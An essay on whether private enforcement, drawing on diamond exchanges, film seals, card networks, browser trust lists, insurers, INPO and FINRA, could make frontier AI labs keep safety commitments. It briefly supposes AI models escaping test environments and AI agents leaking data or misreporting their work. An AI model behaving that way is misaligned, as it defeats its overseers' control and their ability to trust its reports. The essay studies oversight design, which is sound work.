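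Adverse selection is a greater danger for SAFA, the planned standards body, than for the Accord, whose signatories already include most of the leading American labs. If SAFA gave its label to any lab that signed its codes, the label would be most valuable to labs with poor reputations. Anthropic and xAI earned very different grades in the AI Safety Index, but if both carried the label, a customer who relied on it could not tell them apart. SAFA could reduce the problem by auditing labs before admitting them and by copying the distributors' rule that a company loses its membership if it refuses an audit.

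AI labs might do better than the chemical companies did. The American chemical programme had 160 member companies by 1996, and most could assume that their own conduct would hardly affect the industry's reputation. Each leading AI lab is so well known that its misconduct could damage the reputation of all the others. King and Lenox also stress that pollution mainly threatened chemical companies' reputations, which they could protect with advertising. Some AI executives believe that a serious failure could destroy their own companies, and the accident research suggests that companies take such dangers more seriously. This is less reassuring about harms to outsiders, such as a hospital whose systems an AI agent breaks into.

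If an AI programme failed as Responsible Care did, the public might not find out. King and Lenox could detect that failure only because the government had required both members and non-members to report the same emissions every year. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. SAFA could ask its members for comparable figures, such as how often their models escaped a test environment and how quickly the lab reported each escape, but it could not compel non-members to provide the figures needed for a comparison.

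## Whether private punishment can hurt: diamonds, films, payment cards and web browsers

The American chemical association never expelled a member for breaking its codes, but private bodies in other trades have imposed penalties that could cost a business most of its income. They could do this because someone controlled something the business needed, such as a trading floor, a chain of cinemas, a card network or a web browser.

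### Diamonds

Diamond dealers in New York settle most of their disputes without judges. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) described how their main exchange, the Diamond Dealers Club, settled them. The club had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list, and its members handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Everyone who joined agreed to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion.

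Members filed about 150 complaints a year, and compulsory conciliation settled most of them. Elected arbitrators decided the rest within ten days of a hearing, whereas a New York court could take three years. The arbitrators could also add a penalty to the damages. When one dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, the arbitrators made the accuser apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

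The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. If he did not pay within ten working days, it posted his picture in its rooms and told the other exchanges in a world federation, which then had twenty members. Each exchange had promised to enforce the others' judgments, so a dealer who defaulted in New York could also lose his business abroad. Dealers commonly buy on 30 or 60 days' credit, and few could carry on without it.

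The club hardly needed inspectors, because the most common breach was failure to pay, which the unpaid seller noticed at once and had good reason to report. Arbitrators could also judge it easily. In the earlier formula, *p* and *q* were both close to one, so even a moderate punishment would deter nonpayment. By contrast, an AI lab that skips a safety test may injure nobody for months, and the people it eventually injures may never learn that it skipped the test.

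Expulsion worked only against dealers whom the rest of the trade also distrusted. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry in the press. Bernstein says the real reason was his published price list, which other dealers disliked. Rapaport had paid his debts and kept his contracts, so the club could not drive him out of the business. He sued, the Federal Trade Commission investigated the club, and the club eventually readmitted him. His list became an established part of the trade, and he became one of the club's arbitrators. Afterwards the club waited for a court to confirm the arbitrators' decision before expelling a member.

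The club had some government backing. New York courts refused to hear disputes that members had agreed to arbitrate, and they could turn an arbitrator's award into a court judgment. Winners rarely asked for a judgment, because losers usually paid to avoid a court case that would publicise their default.

De Beers had more power than the exchanges. It controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds and sold them ten times a year to between 150 and 200 chosen dealers. It fixed the price of each box and did not invite back a dealer who refused one. It also made clear to new cutting centres that their supply depended on setting up exchanges and arbitration. De Beers could punish without anyone else's consent, though it used this power to protect its cartel as well as honest trading.

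Richman argues in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* that courts alone could not have enforced agreements between diamond dealers, because a defaulter can take the stones abroad and sell them. Dealers relied instead on family and religious ties, especially among Orthodox Jews. Those ties covered less of the trade as it spread. By 2008 Indian firms polished nine out of ten diamonds, and although the leading Indian families had strong networks too, Richman expected further globalisation to test the system severely. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017), Richman reported that merchants trusted one another less and had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

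### Films

Hollywood's studios adopted a Production Code in 1930, which barred films that would lower the moral standards of their audience, but they enforced it weakly at first. Weekly cinema attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and sex sold tickets, so each studio could gain by breaking the rules while the others kept them. A studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a jury of executives from other studios. Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, explains that the jury usually sided with the studio because each juror knew he might be the next to appeal. A standards body run by AI labs would have the same reason to be lenient with its members.

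In 1934 the studios' trade association closed this escape route. Its new Production Code Administration, headed by Joseph Breen, vetted scripts before filming and gave approved films a seal. A member that released a film without the seal faced a $25,000 fine. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York, whose members thought more about the industry's finances than about any one film, and few appeals succeeded.

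The studios' control of cinemas gave the seal its force. Five companies made most of the important films and also owned cinemas. In 1945 they had interests in only about 17 per cent of American cinemas, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted by Digital History, but these included many of the city-centre ones that showed new films first. According to Koppes, the studios' chains took in 50 to 80 per cent of box-office revenue. The big companies would not distribute a film without a seal, so a producer who defied Breen lost most of the market.

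The studios had strong reasons to keep this private arrangement going, including the threat of government regulation. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that states could censor films, seven states did so, and some reformers wanted a federal board. The Catholic Church was threatening a national boycott, and its boycott in Philadelphia had already cut takings at neighbourhood cinemas by 15 to 20 per cent. Maltby adds in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that the studios worried even more about antitrust action, and found it less damaging to make concessions on the content of films than on their control of the market.

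The Justice Department still brought an antitrust suit against eight film companies in 1938, partly for restricting independent distributors' access to first-run films, according to EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters*. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled against the studios' control of cinemas. Independent and foreign films could then reach first-run cinemas without a seal, as *The Decline of the Code* explains. In 1952 the Court gave films free-speech protection, which also weakened the threat of state censorship.

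United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal in 1953. The comedy used forbidden words such as "virgin" and "seduce", and the controversy helped make it a hit, according to TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*. At the end of that year RKO opened *The French Line*, which lacked a seal because of Jane Russell's costume and dance. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin's *The Censorship Story* (1954) reported that the film took $57,000 in six days at one St Louis cinema. That was more than twice the $25,000 fine, although RKO would not have kept all of it. The fine had not risen since 1934, while consumer prices had roughly doubled.

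Motion Picture Herald reported that the trade association imposed the fine. Its *Resubmit RKO "Line" to PCA* (1954) noted that the association could suspend RKO or cancel its membership if it lost an appeal and still refused to pay. RKO was probably more worried about the cinemas. Motion Picture Daily reported that several large chains refused to show the film without a seal, including RKO Theatres, which no longer belonged to the studio. RKO revised the film and resubmitted it, but Breen's office rejected it again.

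The seal therefore kept some power for a few years after the studios lost their cinemas, but only while each chain chose to respect it. In 1955 United Artists released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a film about drug addiction, after the Production Code Administration had refused it a seal. United Artists again risked only the $25,000 fine, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *“Man With the Golden Arm” Opens Without Hollywood Seal of Approval*. The industry replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

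### Payment cards

Any business that accepts payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for protecting card data. The card networks founded a council to write the standard, but the networks set the fines, according to the PCI Security Standards Council (2012). The networks had a financial reason to care because, according to Help Net Security's *Understanding PCI compliance fines*, customers were liable for the first $50 of fraudulent charges and the networks for the rest.

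The penalty passes down a chain of contracts. The two largest networks charge the acquiring bank, which processes a shop's card payments. The bank then withholds the amount of the charge from the shop's card takings, according to the law firm BakerHostetler (2015). Since the bank already holds the money, a shop that objects has to sue to get it back. American Express and Discover usually have contracts with shops and charge them directly.

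A bank can also stop processing a shop's card payments altogether. LexisNexis' *Payment Card Industry Regulations* (2013) describes one bank that threatened to do this to a chain of stores and put cash machines in them instead. A federal appeals court has also supported the system. In a case involving the restaurant company Landry's, it ruled that merchants can be responsible for reimbursing financial institutions after a data breach, according to CU Times' *Merchant Tries to Do Endrun Around Its Data Breach Obligation* (2023).

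Compliance is nevertheless poor. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites surveys by the telecoms company Verizon in which the share of fully compliant organisations fell from 43.4 per cent in 2020 to 32.4 per cent in 2022 and 14.3 per cent in 2023. The last fall may be temporary, because organisations were preparing for a new version of the standard. A business that misses even one requirement counts as non-compliant, so these figures do not mean that most shops leave card data unprotected.

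Part of the problem is that the card networks suffer from fraud but have left much of the checking to the acquiring bank, which has to police its own customer. The bank makes money from every payment it processes, and if it is strict, it may lose the customer to a more relaxed bank.

The routine fines are also small. Industry sources put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, or at most $1.2 million a year. Suppose neglecting security saves a large retailer $3 million a year and carries a 5 per cent annual chance of a breach that would bring $20 million in charges. The expected charges of $1 million a year plus the maximum fine come to $2.2 million, so neglecting security still saves money unless the retailer also expects to lose customers.

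Park and Hastings recommend publicity and an independent monitor instead of much larger fines, because some businesses might stop taking cards if fines rose too far. Few banks would want to cut off a big retailer, since both would lose heavily.

### Web browsers

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate that shows the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser has a list of trusted authorities. If a browser maker removes an authority from the list, visitors to sites that use that authority's certificates see a warning that the connection may be unsafe. The authority's customers then have to buy certificates elsewhere, which leaves it with almost nothing to sell.

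An industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, writes common rules for certificates. A rule passes only if two-thirds of the certificate authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers that vote support it. The forum cannot punish anyone, but Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each decide which authorities to trust, and they have ended the public certificate business of several.

| Authority | Breach | Removal | Outcome |
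|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | An intruder issued more than 500 false certificates in July 2011, and the company did not tell the public | Google, Mozilla and Microsoft began to withdraw trust on 29 August 2011, as soon as the attack became known | Bankruptcy on 20 September 2011 |
| Symantec | Years of certificates issued without proper checks, some by poorly supervised partners | Chrome rejected certificates from before June 2016 in April 2018, and the rest from October 2018 | Sale of the business to a rival, DigiCert, in 2017 |
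| Entrust | Repeated rule violations and slow correction, which came to a head in 2024 | Chrome stopped trusting certificates issued after 11 November 2024, but accepted older ones until they expired | Sale of its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo, in 2025 |

DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, had endangered people. Somebody used a false DigiNotar certificate for google.com to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The Dutch government also relied on DigiNotar, and Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates on government sites. Mozilla ended this exception within days, after an investigation found that an intruder might also have reached the systems that issued those certificates.

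Symantec was much harder to punish. It had issued about 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates in 2015, so removing it overnight would have broken many innocent owners' websites. In March 2017 Google's engineers said that Symantec had failed to check at least 30,000 certificates properly. Symantec called this exaggerated and said the true number was 127. The browser makers then gave websites more than a year to find another supplier. Even so, over 1 per cent of the million most popular sites still used Symantec certificates in October 2018, and Mozilla postponed its final step.

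A threat to cut off a third of the web immediately would not have been credible. The phased removal solved this problem, which often protects large offenders. A gatekeeper in AI could copy the approach by refusing a lab's next model while continuing to serve its existing ones.

Entrust's case is the most relevant to safety rules, because nobody had shown that its errors harmed any internet user. It had left required information out of about 26,000 certificates. The rules gave it five days to revoke them, but it delayed, arguing that revocation would disrupt its customers. Google acted because Entrust had repeatedly promised to improve and had not. The browser makers punished Entrust for being unreliable before an accident happened, whereas AI companies have so far faced serious consequences mainly after visible accidents.

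Good detection made this possible. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, so anyone can search them for mistakes. Independent researchers supply much of the evidence against certificate authorities, which have to explain their errors on public forums. Frontier labs have no equivalent log of their internal models or safety tests.

Browser makers can also set stricter rules than the forum does. In 2019 they supported a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, but the certificate authorities voted it down. A few months later, Apple announced that its browser would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020. Other browser makers followed, and the certificate authorities had to comply.

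This power is open to abuse, particularly because Google runs its own certificate authority and could gain from a rival's removal. The public evidence makes an unfair decision easier to spot. Mozilla and Apple also made their own decisions about Entrust and set different cut-off dates, which is some reassurance that Google was not simply eliminating a competitor.

### Who could do this to an AI lab

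Browser makers are effective because they can act alone, they suffer when users stop trusting the web, and they earn little or nothing from the companies they punish. Acting alone also avoids most of the legal danger of a joint refusal to deal. Like acquiring banks, most potential gatekeepers in AI can act alone but lose income when they do.

Suppose a cloud provider earns $2 billion a year in profit from a lab, and believes the lab's carelessness creates a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident that would cost the provider $50 billion. Cutting off the lab would save the provider an expected $500 million a year but lose it $2 billion in profit. The provider would keep the lab as a customer, even if the accident would cost the public far more than $50 billion.

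**Chip makers.** Nvidia could refuse to sell to a lab that broke its safety promises, and a lab that lost its supply for a year might fall behind. But Nvidia cannot take back chips it has already sold, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Nvidia also wants AI companies to grow as fast as possible because they buy its products. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it owns shares in OpenAI. Its chief executive has publicly opposed industry-wide coordination on safety.

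The cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google could act faster, because they can switch off the computers they rent out. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts. Parler went offline for about a month, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore it. A frontier lab would be harder to replace as a customer than Parler, and the providers own parts of the labs they would have to punish. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to court filings that year.

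These stakes give the providers something to lose if a lab causes a disaster. An investor can ask for private briefings and press for changes that an ordinary supplier could not demand. But it has little reason to announce a breach that would lower the value of its shares. Google, Meta and xAI also run their own data centres, so no outside cloud provider could switch off most of their work.

**App stores.** Apple and Google control which apps most phone users can easily install. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, three US senators asked both companies to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores. Both apps stayed in the stores, and X restricted the image tool. Removal would hurt a lab that depends on consumers but would not affect models that businesses use through the cloud or that a lab uses only internally. Google sells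 a competing chatbot, and Apple has chosen Google's models to power Siri, so a rival could question either company's motives.

Large customers, such as banks or hospital groups, could refuse to buy from a lab that hasn't had an independent audit, much as Ford and General Motors required an environmental certificate from their suppliers. These customers have a direct interest in whether an AI agent leaks their data or misreports its work, but much less in whether the lab secures an unreleased model. A customer that waits for a safer product may also fall behind competitors that don't wait.

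A powerful customer can also use its leverage against a lab's safety rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, but the company kept the limits.

### Insurers

Insurers have a better motive than most suppliers to enforce safety, because they pay when something goes wrong. That motive led fire insurers in the United States to back a lasting system of safety testing. In 1893, when electric light was new and often caused fires, an electrical engineer named William Henry Merrill went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. The next year, with insurers' support, he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

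UL tested products such as wires, switches and fire doors, and let manufacturers put its label on those that passed. It also sent inspectors to factories to check that later products matched the tested ones. Insurers could charge more for a building with unapproved equipment or refuse to cover it, which gave builders a reason to look for the label. Manufacturers eventually paid for the tests, but UL's reputation depended on insurers and inspectors believing the results.

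Government gradually strengthened the system. Cities wrote electrical safety codes into law, and federal workplace rules now require an approved laboratory to certify many kinds of equipment. UL also had an easier technical problem than AI evaluators do. It could overload a wire until it burned, and insurers saw enough fires every year to learn which products caused them. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to set premiums from.

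Many insurers have responded to this uncertainty by trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the insurance data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude harm involving generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use various AI exclusions. An insurer that excludes AI harm protects itself, but it doesn't instruct labs on safety or offer them a discount for being careful.

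A smaller group of insurers sells cover designed for AI, and some of it resembles UL's model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up whose founders want insurance to encourage safer AI, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Outside auditors test an agent for problems such as data leaks and harmful output, and certification can help its maker get insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced cover based on this certification in early 2026. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian firm, has offered policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London since 2025.

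These policies are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI products. They could make a customer-service agent more reliable, but they give insurers little influence over how a frontier lab trains its next model. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. Anthropic has since raised more than $81 billion from its share sale, so losing a policy of that size would hardly stop its work.

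A policy limit also weakens the insurer's motive to prevent the largest losses. An insurer with a $300 million limit pays the same amount whether an accident causes $300 million of damage or $30 billion, so it gains nothing from a precaution that would only reduce damage above the limit. It may also worry that one fault in a popular model will produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which would give it a good reason to sell less cover.

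An insurer would have more power if labs could not operate without a policy. US law requires nuclear plants to have financial protection against accidents. No such law applies to frontier AI, so a lab that finds an insurer's safety conditions too strict can go without insurance.

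## How much the regulator mattered: nuclear power and stockbroking

The private bodies that inspect American nuclear plants and stockbrokers have each worked beside a federal regulator, and those regulators were responsible for some of what looks like private enforcement. People who favour a private safety body for AI often cite both as precedents because they have inspected powerful companies for decades. The nuclear body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and one of the plants' main insurers reads its confidential reports. The stockbrokers' body is FINRA, which Hassabis and SAFA's planners took as their model.

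### How INPO inspects

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that obeying federal rules was not enough and recommended that the industry set and enforce its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant in the United States joined.

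INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other utilities. They watch operators at work, look for problems found on earlier visits, and present their conclusions to the utility's chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Its standards go beyond the legal minimum, but it has no legal authority to impose them, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. At that time INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

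INPO shares its ratings with the utilities but not with the public. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a closed session and showed them every company's ratings by name. A chief executive might dismiss a government inspector as someone who had never run a plant, but could not easily dismiss the other chief executives that way, because they ran plants themselves.

A bad rating could also raise a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited to insure one another against damage to a plant and the cost of replacement electricity while the plant is shut. The insurer receives INPO's evaluations and has used the ratings in setting premiums. Because the utilities share the insurer's losses, each pays part of the cost when another is careless.

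INPO's officials told GAO that publishing the evaluations would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. They were probably right, but secrecy also kept safety information from the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published about 90 safety notices a year, and over two years it dropped about 12 more because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1993 a watchdog group compared secret INPO reports with public NRC ones and found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

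### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of INPO's power took place at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described the history in a letter to the company's board. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. Its team told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. The company's managers were so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO sent a special letter about it. In April 1986 INPO sent another team, and Pate travelled to Philadelphia to see Everett and Austin privately about a recent error with the reactor's control rods. The next evaluation, that October,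 raised the rating to 4.

The NRC was making no more headway than INPO. It had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for breaches caused by staff errors, according to NRC records. In June 1986 it published an assessment that criticised the managers in much the same terms as INPO had, and in November its chairman met Everett privately.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when nothing improved, they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

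In its recovery plan that August, the company put most of the blame on the operators. Pate warned a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the approach at headquarters had not changed and any improvements would probably not last. The NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's account when its managers appeared before them in September. Later that month INPO's inspectors returned and gave the closed plant another 5. They presented their findings in October, and Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

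INPO then asked for the company's internal investigation. The company refused until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts. In December, an INPO manager went through about seven inches of interview notes at headquarters. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it on 29 January and wrote that it raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, and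 Everett also left the company that year.

The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was therefore at most 0.5% of the cost.

### What INPO added

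INPO had accurately described the plant's problems 27 months before the shutdown. It had held private meetings, carried out extra inspections and given its lowest rating, but the company had changed little. The NRC's order then cost the company more than any private penalty had. In the earlier formula, INPO could supply *q*, a credible judgment that the plant was badly run, but only the state could impose a large enough *F*.

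INPO did contribute. The NRC's own fines had not fixed the plant either, and without Pate's letter the managers who had let the problem grow might have kept their jobs. They were also under pressure from the state. The governor of Pennsylvania had asked the NRC for public hearings a week before Austin resigned, and the state's utility commission had opened a case over the shutdown. But Pate could tell the board, with the authority of the whole industry, that the company's leaders were at fault. According to an NRC assessment, the company accepted the depth of its problems only after considerable prodding from the NRC and other outside organisations.

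INPO also used the NRC as a threat. A letter explaining a rating of 5 to the officials who would decide on a restart was much worse for a plant than the private rating alone. INPO's ratings worked partly because officials with the power to act on them could read them. The NRC's inspectors were stationed at the plants and had access to the reports, although the agency later made rules against basing regulatory action on them.

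Six outsiders who worked alongside the staff every night found the operators sleeping, which neither organisation had discovered for itself. When the company ignored them, they could take the matter to the government. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would also see staff at work, but they would need somewhere to take a warning that the company had ignored.

### Hostages of each other

The most influential account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. He described an extraordinary change in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and credited much of it to the industry's self-regulation. His title refers to the belief, which spread among the utilities after 1979, that a serious accident at any plant would ruin them all. On this view, each utility accepted inspection because its survival depended on the country's worst operator.

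Safety improved. A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. But every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as researchers did in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. INPO and the NRC could still both miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

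The belief in a shared fate had some basis. The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill held that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. That is probably too simple, because rising costs and slower growth in demand had led utilities to cancel many reactors before the accident. A clearer case came in 2011, when Germany closed eight reactors within months of the Fukushima disaster in Japan, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them.

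Even where the belief is true, it does not make a careless company careful. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 50 utilities $1 billion in new rules and lost business. One utility saves $5 million a year by neglecting its plant, which raises the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The neglect costs the industry an expected $50 million a year, but the careless utility bears only $1 million of that, so it comes out $4 million ahead, leaving aside damage to its own plant. The other 49 utilities lose $49 million, which gives them a good reason to pay for a strict inspector. Shared fate can explain why the utilities founded INPO, but it did not stop Philadelphia Electric from ignoring INPO's warnings.

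The oil industry had a similar motive but did much less. According to the commission, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked between 2004 and 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards but was also its main lobbyist, and one industry representative said its standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The federal regulator then copied many of those standards into law. When the commission considered recommending an INPO for oil, its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

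The state also creates much of the shared fate. An accident at one utility hurts the others mainly because governments respond by tightening rules or refusing permission for everybody. It does not drive customers away from the other utilities, since customers cannot easily tell which plant their electricity comes from. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission thought absolute reliance on government permission was one of the features nuclear power shared with oil. Companies that did not expect their government to respond this way would have less to fear from one another's accidents.

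### How stockbrokers came under FINRA

Stock traders in New York first agreed on common rules in 1791, and for more than a century the exchanges disciplined their members with little government involvement. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but soon found it too small to watch the many dealers who traded outside the exchanges. *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, describes what followed.

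Under the Maloney Act of 1938, dealers could form associations that registered with the SEC, wrote rules, and enforced them along with federal law. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the first in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but the Act let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Without the Act, denying those discounts might well have been illegal, since the Supreme Court ruled against the dress designers' boycott in 1941.

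Congress kept expanding the government's role. From 1975 the SEC had to approve NASD's rule changes and could rewrite its rules. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost everyone who trades securities. In 2007 NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which receives no federal money and is funded by members' fees and fines.

When FINRA suspects a breach, its staff investigate and a panel holds a hearing. The panel can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar an individual from working for any member firm. The loser can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC, which examines the case afresh and can change or cancel the penalty. Further appeals go to a federal appeals court and then to the Supreme Court.

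### Dealers who kept prices apart

NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, and in the 1990s it failed to stop its members from overcharging investors there. Dealers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, both in steps of an eighth of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. This kept the gap between the two prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have cut it to 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares would have paid an extra $125.

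Within days of the first newspaper reports, dealers in several large stocks, including Microsoft, began to quote odd eighths, which they had avoided by custom. The Justice Department concluded that dealers had enforced the custom by harassing those who broke it. Twenty-four firms settled with the department in 1996, and dealers later paid investors about $1 billion. The SEC censured NASD, which had seen signs of the problem since 1990, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement.

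NASD had staff, legal powers and a federal supervisor, the SEC, but still overlooked a practice that profited many of its most influential members. Two academics were able to expose it because the price quotes were public. The members had enforced a rule among themselves quite effectively, at their customers' expense. The SEC had been slow too, so a public supervisor did not guarantee a quick response.

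### Advisers who found new jobs

A later study shows that punishment can fail even when a bad record is public. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's online register of brokers to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, such as a settled complaint or a regulator's penalty, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have worse records.

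Employers did punish misconduct, but others partly undid the punishment. Egan and his colleagues suspect that the worst firms survive by serving customers who never look at the register. Businesses that buy AI are probably more careful, but they too would have to read a standards body's findings and care about them. The study also depended on FINRA's power to make every broker file a record. A body that only some labs had joined would have no data on the rest.

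### The Alpine ruling

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in financial trouble, raised a fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. A FINRA panel found that it had charged unreasonable fees and seized customers' shares. The panel ordered it to stop and expelled it, but the expulsion did not take effect while Alpine appealed. FINRA later accused the firm of violating the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately.

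Alpine argued that Congress had given a private company too much power. In November 2024 the appeals court issued a preliminary ruling that Alpine would probably win on one point. Federal law bars a firm expelled from FINRA from trading securities, so FINRA may not expel a firm through the fast track until the SEC has reviewed the case or the firm has let the deadline to appeal pass. The court left FINRA's other penalties, including fines and censures, alone because the SEC can reverse them later.

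The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, and FINRA proposed a rule change the same day to protect its expulsions from further challenges, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. In April 2026 a district judge sided with FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims, holding that FINRA was a private body under sufficient SEC oversight, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

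FINRA has thus kept nearly all its powers, but the case shows that enforcement can be slow. FINRA charged Alpine in August 2019 and confirmed the firm's expulsion in March 2025, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. An AI lab could train several generations of models in that time.

### How closely AI resembles either industry

| | Nuclear power | Stockbroking | Frontier AI |
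|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 operators in 2011 | About 3,300 | A handful of leading American labs, plus Chinese labs and developers of open models |
| Shared exposure to an accident | High, mainly through government reactions | Low for one firm's fraud, high in a crash | Unclear, and possibly total in a catastrophe |
| Competition between members | Weak in INPO's early years | Strong | Very strong |
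| Agreed measures of safety | Many, such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses | Many, such as cash reserves, fees and customer losses | Few |
| Regulator's strength | Licences, inspectors on site and shutdown orders | Control over rules and penalties | Drastic but irregular intervention |

The small number of leading labs is an advantage. If only five companies equally shared the $50 million expected loss in the nuclear example, the careless one would bear $10 million of it, and skipping a precaution to save $5 million would no longer be worth the risk. But an AI lab may gain far more than $5 million by skipping one. Shaming also requires every major lab to take part, and in July 2026 xAI was the only one outside the Frontier Model Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

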